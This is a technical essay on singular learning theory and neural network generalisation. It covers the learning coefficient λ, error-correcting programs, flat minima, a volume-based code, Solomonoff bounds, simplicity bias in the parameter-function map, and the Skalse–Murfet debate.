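Adding a 30-symbol error-correcting routine to a program of 100 symbols lowers λ from 50 to 40. With 10,000 observations, the leading terms then favour the longer program by 92 nats. A 60-symbol routine would raise λ to 55, and the leading terms would favour the shorter program. A routine of r symbols that corrects C errors in a program of k symbols lowers λ only when r < kC/(C + 1), so a routine as long as the program it corrects cannot lower λ.

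The result would be different if the prior covered only exact programs. Two programs that always give the same answers would then keep their prior odds, however much data arrived. If each extra binary symbol halved the prior, the odds against the longer program, with its 30 extra symbols, would stay at about a billion to one.

A routine that reruns the code and counts votes need not grow much with the code, which seems to give long programs an advantage. But the calculation above is a best case. A misread instruction might erase the record of earlier runs, or send the machine into a loop that uses up its remaining steps. A single error would then spoil the vote, and the symbol involved would again contribute ½.

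Murfet and Troiani leave open whether error correction can lower the λ of a Turing machine overall. They think majority voting can help if the error-correcting routine is itself free of errors, and they regard errors in that routine as the real difficulty. John von Neumann showed that a machine with unreliable parts can compute reliably if it repeats each step and takes a vote, and Ilir Çapuni and Péter Gács have constructed Turing machines that withstand certain faults. These results show that a routine can protect a computation, but not that it lowers λ by more than its own symbols raise it.

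The reduction in λ also depends on reading one stored symbol several times. If the program instead stores three copies, with separate error probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, and reads each once, the vote fails with probability about ε₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₃ + ε₂ε₃. The volume where H < δ is proportional to δ^(3/4), so the three copies contribute ¾ to λ. A single unprotected symbol contributes only ½, so copying increases λ even if the voting itself adds nothing.

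### How far the result depends on the noise

With Kolmogorov complexity, changing the universal machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for λ, and it is unclear to them what form one could take. Suppose a universal machine reads every table entry three times and acts on the majority reading. A symbol that used to add ½ to λ now adds ¼, even in a program with no error-correction routine. Because λ multiplies log n, the difference grows with the amount of data. Murfet and Troiani give a more extreme example, a universal machine that recognises part of a program and takes the result from a built-in table. Errors in that part then have no effect.

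Their noise model also makes correction easier than it might be elsewhere. Whenever the machine needs a value it worked out earlier, it effectively works it out again, with fresh readings all the way back to the description tape. An error can therefore affect one use of a value but not the next, whereas a machine that stored the wrong value would repeat the mistake.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between two programs that compute the same function, a position they call structural Bayesianism. This is right in their model, even though the data contain no direct observations of how either program works. Both programs give the data the same probability, but the posterior favours the one with the lower λ because more of the noisy programs around it also predict well. This matters for prediction because a finite data set never proves that the error probabilities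 are exactly zero. The expected excess loss of the averaged prediction is about λ/n, so the remaining uncertainty adds less to the loss near a program that corrects errors.

### Whether short descriptions are the typical case

One reader objected to Murfet's original argument, saying that a bias towards short descriptions is well understood for typical Bayesian models and that neural networks are the exception. Murfet replied that the familiar link between low free energy and short descriptions is a feature of regular models, which are not typical in machine learning. He conceded that his own example, a noisy Turing machine, might not be typical either, since it is neither a neural network nor a standard statistical model. He claimed only that it is a mistake to assume that intuitions from regular models carry over.

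Murfet is right that singular models are common. But his reply is too broad if "description" means a description of the data, because a singular model's free energy is still a code length for the data. His argument applies to the length of the program or the number of symbols it uses, neither of which determines λ. He later co-wrote the paper by Urdshals and colleagues on codes for singular models.

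### Neural networks

No one has shown that training a neural network favours error correction, and Murfet said in 2024 that this was unknown. His result is about the Bayesian posterior, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he says that the step from the posterior to gradient descent has no rigorous justification. Researchers can use the Bayesian theory to form hypotheses about training, but they have to test them by experiment.

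Even for the posterior, the majority vote doesn't apply directly to a network. The noisy machine draws a new sample each time it reads a symbol, but a network uses the same value of a weight every time. If a misread symbol kept its wrong value through all three readings, the vote would fail with probability ε and the contribution to λ would return to ½. A network can protect a calculation by spreading it over separate weights, but each of those may add to λ, like the three copies above. A network may also be insensitive to a weight for other reasons, such as a tanh unit operating where its curve is almost flat.

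Some attention heads in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, take over when researchers disable another head. Murfet suggested these "backup heads" as a possible example of error correction in trained networks. They show that a trained network can contain redundancy, but the redundancy could have other causes. To test Murfet's idea, researchers would need to compare networks that fit equally well with and without backup heads, and find out whether the backups lower λ and whether training produces them more often as a result.

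## The view that description length survives if it is redefined

Murfet's argument concerns the number of symbols in a program. For a neural network, we can also measure how many digits it takes to state the weights precisely enough. If small changes to a weight hardly affect the predictions, we can round it heavily and send a shorter message. Researchers tried to extend the MDL principle to neural networks this way in the 1990s, and two recent theorems show that a version of it works for singular models.

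### Flat minima

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple*, considered rounding each weight to one of a fixed set of values and sending each value in a code matched to its probability. But the code length jumps when a weight moves from one value to the next, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, measured how precisely we need to state each weight. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights over which the error stays roughly constant. Inside such a region they fit a box around the trained weights. The sides of the box show how far the weights can move without changing the outputs by more than a small tolerance. If weight i can move by Δᵢ in either direction, describing all the weights takes about

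−Σ log₂ Δᵢ

bits, plus a constant. A sharp minimum therefore has a longer description than a flat one.

Their training method minimises the training error plus a multiple of this length. In one test, networks with 20 hidden units learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples. Over ten runs, ordinary training exceeded the lowest achievable error rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and the new method exceeded it by at most 0.25. The new method left only one hidden unit active. In another test, it switched off a superfluous unit by giving it incoming weights of about −30, so a short description in this sense does not require small weights. These networks were tiny, and the comparison involved whole training methods, so it doesn't show that flatness by itself improved the predictions.

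### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that we can change the flatness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's input weights therefore doubles its output, and halving its output weights cancels the change.

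Suppose a network with one such unit models y as b·max(0, ax) plus noise of variance 1. The inputs are positive with an average square of 1, and the true function is y = x. For positive a, the excess loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every pair of weights with ab = 1 gives the true function. The curvature of the loss perpendicular to this curve is a² + b². It is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 10,000 at a = 100, b = 0.01, although the network computes the same function at both points.

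Dinh and colleagues prove that if the loss of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has nonzero curvature at a minimum, the same function can be written with different weights at which the curvature is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling the weights can make the loss sharp in many directions at once.

Measuring the volume of the whole low-loss region doesn't solve the problem if the weights are unbounded. In the example, the region gets narrower as a grows, but its total area is still infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum in such a network has a low-loss region of infinite volume, unless one of the layers is entirely zero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

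Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box is less sensitive to rescaling. In the example, the tolerance for a becomes 100 times larger and the tolerance for b 100 times smaller, so the volume stays the same. But if a unit has ten input weights and one output weight, doubling the input weights and halving the output weight multiplies the volume by 2⁹, which shortens the description of the same function by nine bits.

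The objection also applies beyond ReLU units. A change of coordinates can stretch or squeeze the space around any minimum, so flatness means little until we specify the parametrization. Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the Bayesian argument for flat minima, which relies on Kullback-Leibler divergences. These divergences stay the same when we reparametrize the distributions, but flatness can change.

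One response is to correct the measure. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along a is b², so multiplying by a² gives 1 everywhere on the line ab = 1. The correction removes the effect of rescaling layers, but not of every change of coordinates. If we wrote a as the cube of a new parameter, the corrected curvature would be 9 instead of 1.

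*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) rescaled a network's weights while training it on images of handwritten digits. The measured sharpness spiked, and the steep gradients briefly changed the function before further training restored almost the same one. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both flat and sharp solutions can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. These results make flatness a poor definition of simplicity, even though it often accompanies good generalisation in practice.

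### Why the learning coefficient survives a change of coordinates

The learning coefficient λ avoids this problem because it is defined through V(ε), the prior probability that the excess loss K is below ε. K(w) depends on w only through the distribution p(x|w), so new coordinates don't change which distributions have a low excess loss. If we also transform the prior so that every set of distributions keeps its probability, V(ε) stays the same for every ε, and therefore so do λ and the multiplicity m.

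For example, let K = w² with a uniform prior on w from 0 to 1, so that λ = ½. Substituting w = u³ gives K = u⁶, and the uniform prior on w becomes a density of 3u² on u. By the earlier rule for products of powers, λ = (2 + 1)/6 = ½. A uniform prior on u would instead give λ = 1/6, because it is a different prior that puts much more of its probability near the truth.

A change of coordinates that is smooth in both directions leaves λ the same under any smooth prior that is positive near the best parameters. It stretches volumes by a factor that is neither zero nor infinite, which affects only the constant in the volume law. Rescaling is smooth in both directions, so the local learning coefficient in the ReLU example is ½ at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), even though the curvatures at these points differ by a factor of 5,000. The substitution w = u³ doesn't qualify, because its inverse has infinite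 slope at zero.

Bounding the weights also removes the infinite volume. If neither weight can exceed 100, the area where |ab − 1| < s is about 18.4s for small s. If the limit is 1,000, it is about 27.6s. The limit changes the constant, but the area is still proportional to s, and so to √ε.

However, λ does not capture some of what flatness was meant to measure. Every minimum of a regular model has λ = d/2, no matter how sharp it is, and its curvature affects only the bounded part of the free energy.

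### A code built from parameter volume

In a singular model, the parameter grid of the regular two-part code wastes bits distinguishing parameters that give the same distribution, so Urdshals and colleagues build the grid from distributions instead of parameters.

The sender and receiver first agree on a tolerance ε and a finite list of distributions from the model, such that every distribution in the model has a divergence of at most ε from one on the list. They then give each listed distribution p* a name of length

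−log (the fraction of the parameter volume whose distributions are within ε of p*).

A coin model illustrates these lengths. Suppose the probability of heads is ½ + w²/4, where w is between 0 and 1. The coin is fair at w = 0, and its bias is 0.59 at w = 0.6. With ε = 1/n, the names have these lengths:

| Tosses, n | Bits to name the fair coin | Bits to name the 0.59 coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
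| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.9 | 11.1 |

The first name grows half as fast as the second, because λ is ¼ at the fair coin and ½ at the other.

To send the data, the sender finds the best-fitting distribution in the model, names the closest one on the list, and encodes the data with it. The redundancy, which is the excess length over the true distribution's code, has three parts:

Rₙ = length of the name + n × (divergence from the truth to p*) + sampling noise.

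Urdshals and colleagues set ε proportional to 1/n and show that the second and third parts then stay bounded. For the second part, Watanabe's theory implies that the best-fitting distribution has a divergence of about 1/n from the truth. Moving to the closest listed distribution adds about another 1/n, so multiplying by n gives a bounded number of nats. For the third part, when p* is this close to the truth, the log ratio of their probabilities has a variance of about 1/n per observation, so the total variance over n observations is also bounded.

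This leaves the length of the name. The list and the data determine p*, so the volume around p* is random. But p* is close to the truth, and the proof shows that the parameters near p* include all those in a small neighbourhood of the truth and lie within a slightly larger one. Both of those volumes follow the volume law, so with ε proportional to 1/n the result is

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

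This matches the penalty in Watanabe's formula, so the code length exceeds the free energy by at most a bounded amount. The same list works for every true distribution in the model, and the sender doesn't need to know λ.

A tolerance of about 1/n gives the best trade-off, as it did for the regular grid. A finer list barely shortens the encoding of the data, because the best-fitting distribution is already off by about 1/n. A list 100 times coarser shortens the name by about λ log 100 = 4.6λ nats, but encoding the data can take about 100 times as many extra nats.

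One step of the construction is approximate. Code lengths must satisfy Kraft's inequality, but the regions around neighbouring distributions overlap, so their shares of the volume can add up to more than 1. Urdshals and colleagues say that careful placement can keep the difference small. If the listed distributions are evenly spaced, no parameter lies in more than N regions, where N does not depend on n. Adding a constant log N nats to the length of every name then restores the inequality.

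### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a finite set of possible outcomes, each with a probability above some fixed minimum under every distribution in the model. Without this minimum, the divergence between two distributions could be small in one direction and huge in the other, and the comparison of volumes would fail. Urdshals and colleagues think the theorem would extend to continuous outcomes. The theorem also requires independent observations, a model that contains the true distribution, and Watanabe's conditions.

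Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independent observations a severe weakness for language, because each word depends on those before it. They suggest treating each full context window as one observation, which is reasonable for pretraining. This approach doesn't cover later training by reinforcement learning, or a model's ability to write a long answer to a prompt.

It also makes the constants very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and stretches of 2,048 tokens, there are 50,000^2,048 possible observations, so the minimum probability is at most 1/50,000^2,048. The constants in the volume comparison grow as this minimum shrinks. The proof's bound on the O_p(1) term includes λ times the logarithm of these constants, and that logarithm is at least about 22,000, while log n is only about 21 for a billion observations. The actual O_p(1) term could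 be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show that λ log n is the larger term for a real language model.

### Short in which language

The free energy was already a code length for the data in both regular and singular models. The new theorem shows that the sender can use the λ log n term to specify a distribution while the remaining excess stays bounded. So for large enough n, a distribution in the model with a lower λ has a shorter description than one with a higher λ, and in this sense the posterior does favor short descriptions.

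Under the redefinition, a hypothesis has a short description if the parameters that express it fill a large share of the parameter space. Balasubramanian's argument for Jeffreys' prior gave every distinguishable distribution equal weight, and so a description of about the same length. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately depart from this and call a hypothesis simple if it can be expressed without specifying the model's parameters precisely. The model's architecture therefore determines which hypotheses have short descriptions.

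A different architecture can reverse the ranking. In the coin model above, the fair coin had a shorter name than the 0.59 coin. If the probability of heads is instead 0.59 + w³/4, with w between −1 and 1, both coins are still in the model, but the flat point moves to 0.59. With a million tosses, the 0.59 coin then has a name of 2.8 bits and the fair coin one of 9.1, although the shortest programs for the two coins have not changed.

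Murfet's error-correcting programs are consistent with this account. If a correction routine lowers λ overall, the program has more working symbols but tolerates larger errors in them, so we can specify it less precisely. Its description in the volume code is therefore short, even though the program is long. The two views agree about what the posterior favours but measure length differently.

Calling this a preference for simplicity is somewhat circular, because a distribution has a short name when its parameter volume is large, and the posterior favours it for the same reason. The theorem adds that names chosen this way lead to an efficient code for the data. It doesn't establish whether the functions that fill much of a neural network's parameter space are simple in any other sense.

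It also doesn't provide a practical way to compress a network, since nobody can list the distributions of a large network or measure the volumes around them. So Urdshals and colleagues tested on the Pythia language models whether estimates of λ track how well ordinary compression works.

### One machine for every sample size

Troiani and Murfet proved a bound, for code lengths under a universal machine, that relates the free energy to program length. Their machine reads an endless tape of random bits and writes an endless output. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. M(x) differs slightly from the earlier distribution m(x), which counted only programs that print x and stop, and M(x) suits data that keep arriving. We call −log M(x) the Solomonoff code length of x, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed using such distributions for prediction.

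The program that reproduces a model's evidence has to work at every sample size. It can't store an arbitrary real parameter, so it uses ever smaller cells of the parameter space, starting with the whole space. Before writing each observation, it may divide the current cell into smaller ones and pick one at random, with probability proportional to that cell's share of the prior. It then draws the observation from the distribution at the cell's centre.

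In the two-parameter example, the program draws the first observation using the parameter values at the centre of a square. It picks a quarter of the square before the second observation, and one of 16 cells in that quarter before the third. It uses the same cell for the fourth. In the long run, the cells shrink to a single point drawn from the prior.

The cells have to shrink at the right rate. At observation t, the program uses a cell small enough that the log probability of any outcome differs by at most 1/t² between the centre and any other point in it. The total error in the log likelihood is then at most

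1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

however many observations there are. This is the source of the factor of about 5 between the program's probability and the evidence, since e^(π²/6) is about 5.2. With a fixed grid, the possible error would grow in proportion to n. If the error at each step were 1/t, the total would grow like log n, as fast as the λ log n term that they want to preserve.

The cells become much finer than the tolerance of 1/n used in the two-part code, but this does not make the code longer, because many neighbouring cells predict the data almost equally well and their probabilities add up. The same thing happened when the mixture code replaced the two-part code for the coin.

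Suppose the universal machine needs a description of ℓ bits to run this program. A random tape begins with that description with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the program writes x. Taking logarithms gives

−log M(x) ≤ Fₙ + ℓ log 2 + π²/6.

The description includes instructions for calculating the model's probabilities and the prior probability of each cell, and a bound on how fast the log probabilities can change. It contains no trained weights, and its length doesn't depend on n or the data. The inequality holds for every data set. Under Watanabe's conditions, we can replace Fₙ with his formula, which makes λ the coefficient of log n in a bound on the Solomonoff code length.

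### Counting branches

The nested cells form a tree in which each cell branches into the smaller cells inside it. According to Troiani and Murfet, Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago used a similar tree in 2026 to describe the learning coefficient λ. For a threshold t, Hennick and Dellago remove every cell that contains no parameter with excess loss K below t. The prior probability that a random path down the tree never enters a removed cell is the probability that K < t. As t goes to zero, the logarithm of this probability divided by log t approaches λ.

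With one parameter between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior, each branching is a choice between left and right and takes one bit to specify. If K = w² and t = 2⁻⁸, the surviving paths are those with w below 1/16, which take four choices to specify. If K = w⁴, the limit is 1/4 and two choices are enough. Eight bits of accuracy in the loss therefore require four bits of information about the parameter when λ = ½, and two when λ = ¼. Apart from the correction for multiplicity, λ is the number of parameter bits needed for each further bit of accuracy.

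### Why the bound does not make the two lengths equal

Troiani and Murfet prove only an upper bound, and in an important case another program describes the data much more briefly than the one that samples from the prior. They don't draw the next conclusion, but it follows from the same inequality they use for their own program.

Suppose the model contains the true distribution q, and a program of k bits can sample from q. The universal machine can run that program too, so M(x) is at least 2^(−k) q(x), and

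−log M(x) ≤ −log q(x) + k log 2.

The Solomonoff code therefore has a redundancy of at most k log 2 nats, however much data arrives, while the redundancy of the evidence grows as about λ log n. When the truth has a finite program and λ is above zero, the difference between the free energy and the Solomonoff code length grows without bound.

How soon the difference matters depends on λ and k. If λ = 100 and the truth has a program of 1,000 bits, λ log n exceeds the length of the program once n passes 1,024. After a million observations, the evidence has a redundancy of about 1,380 nats, against at most 693 for the Solomonoff code. If λ = 10, the crossover takes about 10³⁰ observations. These figures ignore the smaller terms in the free energy.

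λ can't be program length in another form, because the program for the fair coin has the same length in both coin models, while λ for that coin is ¼ in the first and ½ in the second.

The two lengths do agree for a typical parameter. If we draw the true parameter at random from the prior and then generate the data from it, the data follow the distribution Zₙ exactly, so no code can have a shorter average length than −log Zₙ, even one based on a universal machine. Together with the upper bound, this means the free energy and the Solomonoff code length differ on average by at most a constant. A typical coin in either model has a bias with endless patternless digits, and any code needs more bits to encode those digits as the data reveal more of them. A coin with a bias of exactly ½ or 0.59 has a short program, but a smooth prior on w gives the set of all such coins probability zero.

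## The view that the bias lies in the map from parameters to functions

In a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, small changes to the weights usually leave every answer the same. Each function therefore corresponds to a region of weights, and that region can have positive prior probability, unlike an exact value of a coin's bias. Ard Louis, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues at Oxford argue that these regions are vastly larger for simple functions than for complex ones, and that this is a large part of why networks generalise.

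Proponents of this view draw a network's weights at random, as developers do before training, and record the function the network computes. The probability of getting a function f this way, P(f), is the total prior probability of all the weight settings that compute f.

### What information theory guarantees

The Oxford group's starting point is a bound inspired by algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity:

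P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. A version with a = 1 follows from the earlier inequality C(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + C(P) + a constant. Rearranging it gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−C(f) + b), where b is C(P) plus the constant. Here P depends only on the network's architecture and the distribution of its random weights, and a fairly short program can specify both.

In 2018, Kamal Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis published the general bound for many kinds of input-output map. No algorithm can compute C(f), so they replaced it with an estimate based on data compression. The constant a adjusts for the scale of that estimate.

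The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability. A function of seven binary inputs has 2⁷ = 128 outputs, so C(f) is at most 128 bits plus a constant. A learner that picks every function with equal probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, therefore satisfies the bound. This means the bound prevents complex functions from being common without guaranteeing that simple ones are. Only experiments can show how close real networks come to the limit.

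### Random networks with seven inputs

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. They used a fully connected network with 10 layers of 40 tanh units. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns that appear along the string. A string that repeats 01 scores low and a random string scores high.

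Earlier studies had found a bias towards simple functions but couldn't change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good performance. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by drawing the weights from normal distributions with standard deviations σ from 1 to 8. When σ is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through a tanh network, which physicists call the ordered regime. When σ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which is called the chaotic regime. In samples of 100 million random networks, the bias weakened as σ rose. Changing σ had little effect on the bias in ReLU networks.

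Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity k grows like 2ᵏ. If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. They found a nearly flat distribution like this at σ = 1. If P(f) were instead proportional to 2^(−0.8k), the total probability at complexity k would grow like 2^(0.2k). Functions of complexity 120 would then have about a million times the total probability of those of complexity 20.

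Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the same balance as an instance of Zipf's law, under which the r-th most probable function has a probability proportional to 1/r. Roughly 2ᵏ functions are at least as simple as one of complexity k, so its rank is about 2ᵏ and its probability is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Under this law, the most probable of all the functions of seven inputs has a probability of about 1.1%. Mingard reports the same pattern across many architectures and data sets, and argues that efficient learning requires it.

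### Predicting what trained networks learn

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks that started with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σ = 8 on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones. Over 1,000 runs for each of three targets, the σ = 1 networks most often found a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically found a more complex one.

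In another test, they trained on 100 inputs and discarded any function above a chosen complexity limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, the error of a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data grew in proportion to the limit. The σ = 1 network's error barely changed, because its bias already kept it away from the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

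They also used Bayes' rule to predict how complex a function a network would learn. The likelihood is 1 if a function fits every training example and 0 otherwise, so the posterior keeps only the functions that fit, in their prior proportions. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − e)ᵐ. With 64 examples, that probability is about 61% for a function with one error among the 128 inputs and 0.1% for a function with 13.

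Nobody can add up these terms for 10³⁸ functions, so they grouped the functions by complexity. For each level k, they found the five functions with the fewest errors, averaged their values of (1 − e)ᵐ, and multiplied the result by the total prior probability of level k. Rescaling these products gave a predicted posterior over complexity.

They compared the prediction with networks trained by a variant of gradient descent, using targets with Lempel-Ziv scores of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. In each case they used 1,000 random starts and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ, and averaging over one or 50 functions instead of five changed it little. They also checked squared-error loss, for which the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network is available. That posterior closely matched the results of training their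 much smaller network.

This is good evidence that the prior largely determines the complexity of the function a small network learns. It is weaker evidence about which function the network learns, since two learners can favour the same level of complexity but different functions. The prediction is also rough, because the formula (1 − e)ᵐ assumes independent draws. The training sets contained no repeated inputs, so a function with one error fits 64 examples with probability 50%, not the 61% the formula gives.

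For images, the evidence is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with layers of 200 tanh units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Test errors rose as they increased σ or added layers, both of which push a network towards the chaotic regime. For the digits, they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the data. Random networks with σ = 2 computed complex functions much more often than those with σ = 1. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the σ = 1 networks shrank.

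These networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate the likelihood, so they argue by analogy with the seven-input case. Changing σ also alters how gradients pass through a deep network, which could affect training for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds.

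The link to Solomonoff's theory is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) noted that a nearly flat distribution over complexity keeps hypotheses of every complexity available, though individual simple hypotheses are more probable than individual complex ones. They left open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff's distribution was superficial or profound.

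### A network that is also a formula

The Lempel-Ziv score has no direct connection to a network's weights. In his thesis, Mingard constructs a network for which such a connection exists. We can write any function of binary inputs as a list of clauses joined by OR, in which each clause joins conditions on single inputs by AND. An example is

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR x₃.

Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The formula's length is the number of conditions, here three. A function's DNF complexity is the length of its shortest DNF formula. Mingard also allows a NOT in front of the whole formula.

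In his network, each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit tests one clause. A weight of 1 requires an input to be 1, a weight of −1 requires it to be 0, and a weight of 0 leaves it out of the clause. The second layer computes the OR of the clauses. The number of non-zero first-layer weights is therefore the length of the formula, and a function's DNF complexity is the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights the network needs to compute it.

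Mingard drew 100 million random networks with four inputs, which together computed all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were generally far more common, and the constant functions were the most common. The clear exceptions were parities, which return 1 if an odd number of certain inputs are 1. They were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length.

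The simplest parity, which returns the first input, shows why. Its formula has length 1. But if any hidden unit tests a clause that doesn't require the first input to be 1, the network wrongly returns 1 for some input that starts with 0. In a random network, each unit includes this requirement with probability ⅓. With seven inputs, the network needs 64 hidden units to express every function, so the probability of this parity is about (⅓)⁶⁴, or 3 × 10⁻³¹.

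Mingard proves that the gap widens as the number of inputs n grows. For a parity of j inputs, −log₂ P(f) grows in proportion to j × 2ⁿ. For a function that returns 1 on only t inputs, it grows no faster than t × (4/3)ⁿ. With 20 inputs and 2¹⁹ hidden units, the first-input function has a probability of roughly 2^(−830,000). A function that returns 1 on a single input string needs a longer formula, of length 20, yet its probability is roughly 2^(−230). Even in a network built around formulas, the function with the shorter formula can be far less probable. This is consistent with the bound, which allows simple functions to be rare.

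Mingard also trained networks with seven inputs and 128 hidden units, using a sampling method that approximates the Bayesian posterior. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. For the seven-input parity, more data made the test results worse. Changing any one input flips this function's output, so a learner that tends to give similar inputs similar outputs will make wrong predictions.

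Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, penalises each non-zero weight in these discrete networks. This roughly multiplies a function's posterior probability by a factor that falls exponentially with its DNF complexity. On the four-input parity, weight decay raised test accuracy from 89% to 100%, and the network found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. A prior based only on random initial weights would not include this bias. Mingard acknowledges that discrete networks of this size leave a gap between his theory and ordinary deep learning.

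### Skalse's objection to singular learning theory

Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard and Louis on related studies, thinks the map from parameters to functions is the right place to look for an explanation of generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that Watanabe's approach leaves out the crucial facts about this map. Its theorems apply to a huge class of models, some of which generalise badly, so the theorems alone can't explain why neural networks generalise well.

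He contrasts a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, with a network that has 500,000 parameters and learns from 50,000 images. He expects the polynomial to generalise poorly, but the network does well. One reader replied that polynomial regressions can also improve as we add higher powers, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. He also thinks it helps little to prove that a model generalises given unlimited data. Classical learning theory already guarantees this for any model of limited flexibility that minimises its training error.

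To make the argument concrete, Skalse proposed a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Most people would guess 1 or x, but according to Skalse the posterior favours x⁴. The coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five parameters, which can vary in many ways while their product stays at 1. He took this to mean that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ, and concluded that a low λ doesn't imply a simple function.

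The conclusion is right, but this model doesn't demonstrate it. If every observation is at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients. That sum changes at a constant rate with θ₁, so λ is ½ at every solution. If the observations cover enough values of x to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes ½, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. The multiplicity is 11 when the true polynomial is 1 and 7 when it is x⁴, which favours the constant.

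The prior also favours the constant f(x) = 1 over x⁴. Suppose every parameter is uniform between −2 and 2. A product of five such numbers is often close to 0 and seldom close to 1, so the prior probability that all the polynomial's coefficients are within 0.1 of those of f(x) = 1 is about 17 times the probability that they are all within 0.1 of those of x⁴.

A different model, f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴, gives Skalse the example he wanted. Take a uniform prior on a and b over a range that includes both functions. The model produces x⁴ at a = b = 0, where the excess loss behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ is ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. It produces the constant 1 at a = 1, b = −1, where λ is 1. If we allow each coefficient an error of 0.001, x⁴ has about 300 times as much prior probability as the constant. A single observation at (1, 1) can't reverse this ordering, because both functions fit it.

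### Murfet's reply

Murfet said he hadn't worked out which function in Skalse's polynomial model had the lower λ, but he accepted that some model would behave as Skalse described and didn't consider this a problem for the theory. Kolmogorov complexity is meant to describe a function independently of any model, whereas λ describes how hard it is to specify that function with the parameters of a particular model. Murfet described λ as measuring how hard it is to refine parameters that are already almost right, and someone can design a model in which refinement is easy near a function that looks complicated.

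Murfet then separated two questions about generalisation. One is how a model can generalise at all when it has more parameters than the data seem to justify, given that the BIC would penalise it heavily. He thought singular learning theory came close to answering this, because its penalty depends on λ rather than the parameter count. The gaps he listed included whether results for unlimited data apply at realistic sample sizes and whether gradient descent behaves like the posterior.

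The other question is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't answer this. Any answer would need facts specific to neural networks, and the theory had produced only a few, such as values or bounds of λ for certain simple networks. He argued that the theory still makes the problem more precise, because we can now ask why networks have a low loss and a low λ on natural data.

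Skalse accepted that this reduction was relevant and non-trivial, and said they did not disagree about the technical claims. He agreed that his polynomial was pathological and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. He also expected the theory to help explain sudden changes during training. Murfet conceded that some introductory posts had given readers the impression that the theory explains why neural networks generalise, and he called Skalse's criticism of those posts fair. He said the theory's main value was in understanding those sudden changes and how structure emerges.

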